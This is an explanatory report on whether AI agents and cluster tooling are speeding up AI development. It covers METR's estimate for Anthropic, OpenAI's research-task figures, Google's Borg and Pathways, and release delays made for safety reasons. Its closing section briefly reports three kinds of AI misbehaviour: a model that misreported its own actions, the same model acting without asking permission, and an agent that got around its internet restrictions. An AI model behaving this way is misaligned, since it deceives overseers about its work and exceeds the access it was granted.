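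OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more specific about which tasks agents can do. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The results vary a lot with the type of work:

| Task | Agents succeed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
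| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

(The infrastructure figure comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).)

Much of this work is cloud engineering. In 2017 OpenAI needed experienced administrators to keep its Kubernetes clusters working, and researchers had to ask them for help. Now agents handle a good part of the troubleshooting. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* mentions that fewer researchers use an internal help channel and that one team closed its staffed support sessions. Agents can therefore make older tools such as Kubernetes more useful, and some of the time a lab saves this way could be credited to either the agents or the tools.

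In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the company's AI agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's people. But the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from humans, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

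### Has AI made AI development faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most careful outside estimate of how much faster an AI developer is improving its models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

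The figure is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other analysis methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

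METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In early 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos followed Opus 4.6 by only two months, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in computing power could be the cause. METR is confident that it isn't, because Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. More chips still explain much of the ordinary pace of progress.

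Most of the cloud and open-source tools, such as PyTorch, Kubernetes and automatic repair, were in use for years before late 2025, so they can't easily explain why progress sped up then either. Some newer systems did arrive at about that time, such as Amazon's very large clusters and dynamic slicing on Google's chips. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw data on how much better Anthropic had become at using its chips. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from infrastructure.

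Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and self-reports may have become more accurate, but nobody has shown that they have. Progress at OpenAI looks less dramatic. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14.

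METR, too, measured gains on benchmarks rather than how long a model takes to build. Anthropic could be getting twice the improvement from development cycles that are as long as before.

### Google's in-house systems

A lab can lead the field without depending on other people's tools, as Google has. It has run its own cluster scheduler, Borg, since the early 2000s, and released Kubernetes about a decade later, in 2014. Several of the engineers who created Kubernetes had worked on Borg and borrowed its main ideas, including the pod, but Google has kept Borg itself private.

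Borg, Google's cluster manager, runs user-facing services and batch jobs on the same machines. The services get high priority, and the batch jobs use the capacity they leave. When a service suddenly needs more, Borg evicts batch jobs and restarts them elsewhere. Google's engineers calculated in 2015 that separating the two kinds of work would require 20–30% more machines in a typical cluster. This is among the best evidence that scheduling acts like extra compute, but it comes from ordinary computing jobs. Large training runs need whole machines, so there is less space to fill.

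For training, Google uses JAX, its own framework, and Pathways, an in-house system that runs one program across thousands of chips. It works roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes the model in JAX as a single Python program.
2. A compiler turns the program into code for Google's TPU chips.
3. Pathways sends the compiled pieces to the machines, tells them when to run, and moves data between groups of chips, even in different buildings.

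Without a central controller like this, every machine typically runs its own copy of the program, and the researcher has to keep the copies in step. In 2022 Google used Pathways to train PaLM on 6,144 chips across two supercomputers. It later trained Gemini with JAX and Pathways, and said that using a single program greatly simplified development, though it gave no timings.

So a company can build leading models without open-source tools, at least if it can pay for equivalents. JAX is open source, but Google wrote it and would have it even if it were not public. Arcee and Prime Intellect, by contrast, could hardly have trained their models without other people's code. An open tool is worth roughly what a lab would otherwise have spent writing its own, and for Google that is small compared with the rest of its budget.

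Google's example supports cloud engineering more than it supports open-source tools. Google trains its models using containers, health checks, spare machines and automatic replacement, and has kept using these methods for two decades although it was free to choose others. Its high goodput on Gemini depended as much on spare machines and fast recovery as on any new idea about AI.

Even so, Google's history doesn't suggest that cloud methods speed up releases. Google had its Borg scheduler long before OpenAI existed, yet OpenAI released GPT-4 nine months before the first Gemini. Google's releases then came at a nearly constant rate through 2025 and sped up in 2026. Google had used Borg for about twenty years, so it is unlikely to have caused either the slow start or the later acceleration.

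### Safety testing and deliberate delays

Some of the time in a development cycle doesn't depend on how well the clusters run. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra but did worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

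OpenAI hoped to reuse the same pretrained model for later versions of GPT-6 after more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements slow down its releases.

Security concerns had already held up training. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release while the company made its research environments more secure. Its largest planned training run was also on hold at the time. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

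Anthropic has made similar decisions, and the delays are long compared with the savings from better tools:

| Change | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|
| Faster checkpoints and recovery (worked example, 60 days of useful training) | about 13 days shorter |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, August 2026 | two weeks longer |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining its next model, from November 2026 to January | at least six weeks longer |
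| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, February to June 2026 | about four months longer |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the six-week training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and didn't follow any particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

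Only Anthropic knows its schedule from before the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out ten days before the company's shares went on sale. A lab can apparently slow the early part of one cycle without slowing its releases, which is another reason not to judge development time by release dates.

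Engineering helps somewhat with safety testing. In April 2025, OpenAI said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and containers let a lab test an agent without giving it access to the rest of the network. But faster tests would only have revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty sooner, and OpenAI would still have had to work out how to train a more honest model.
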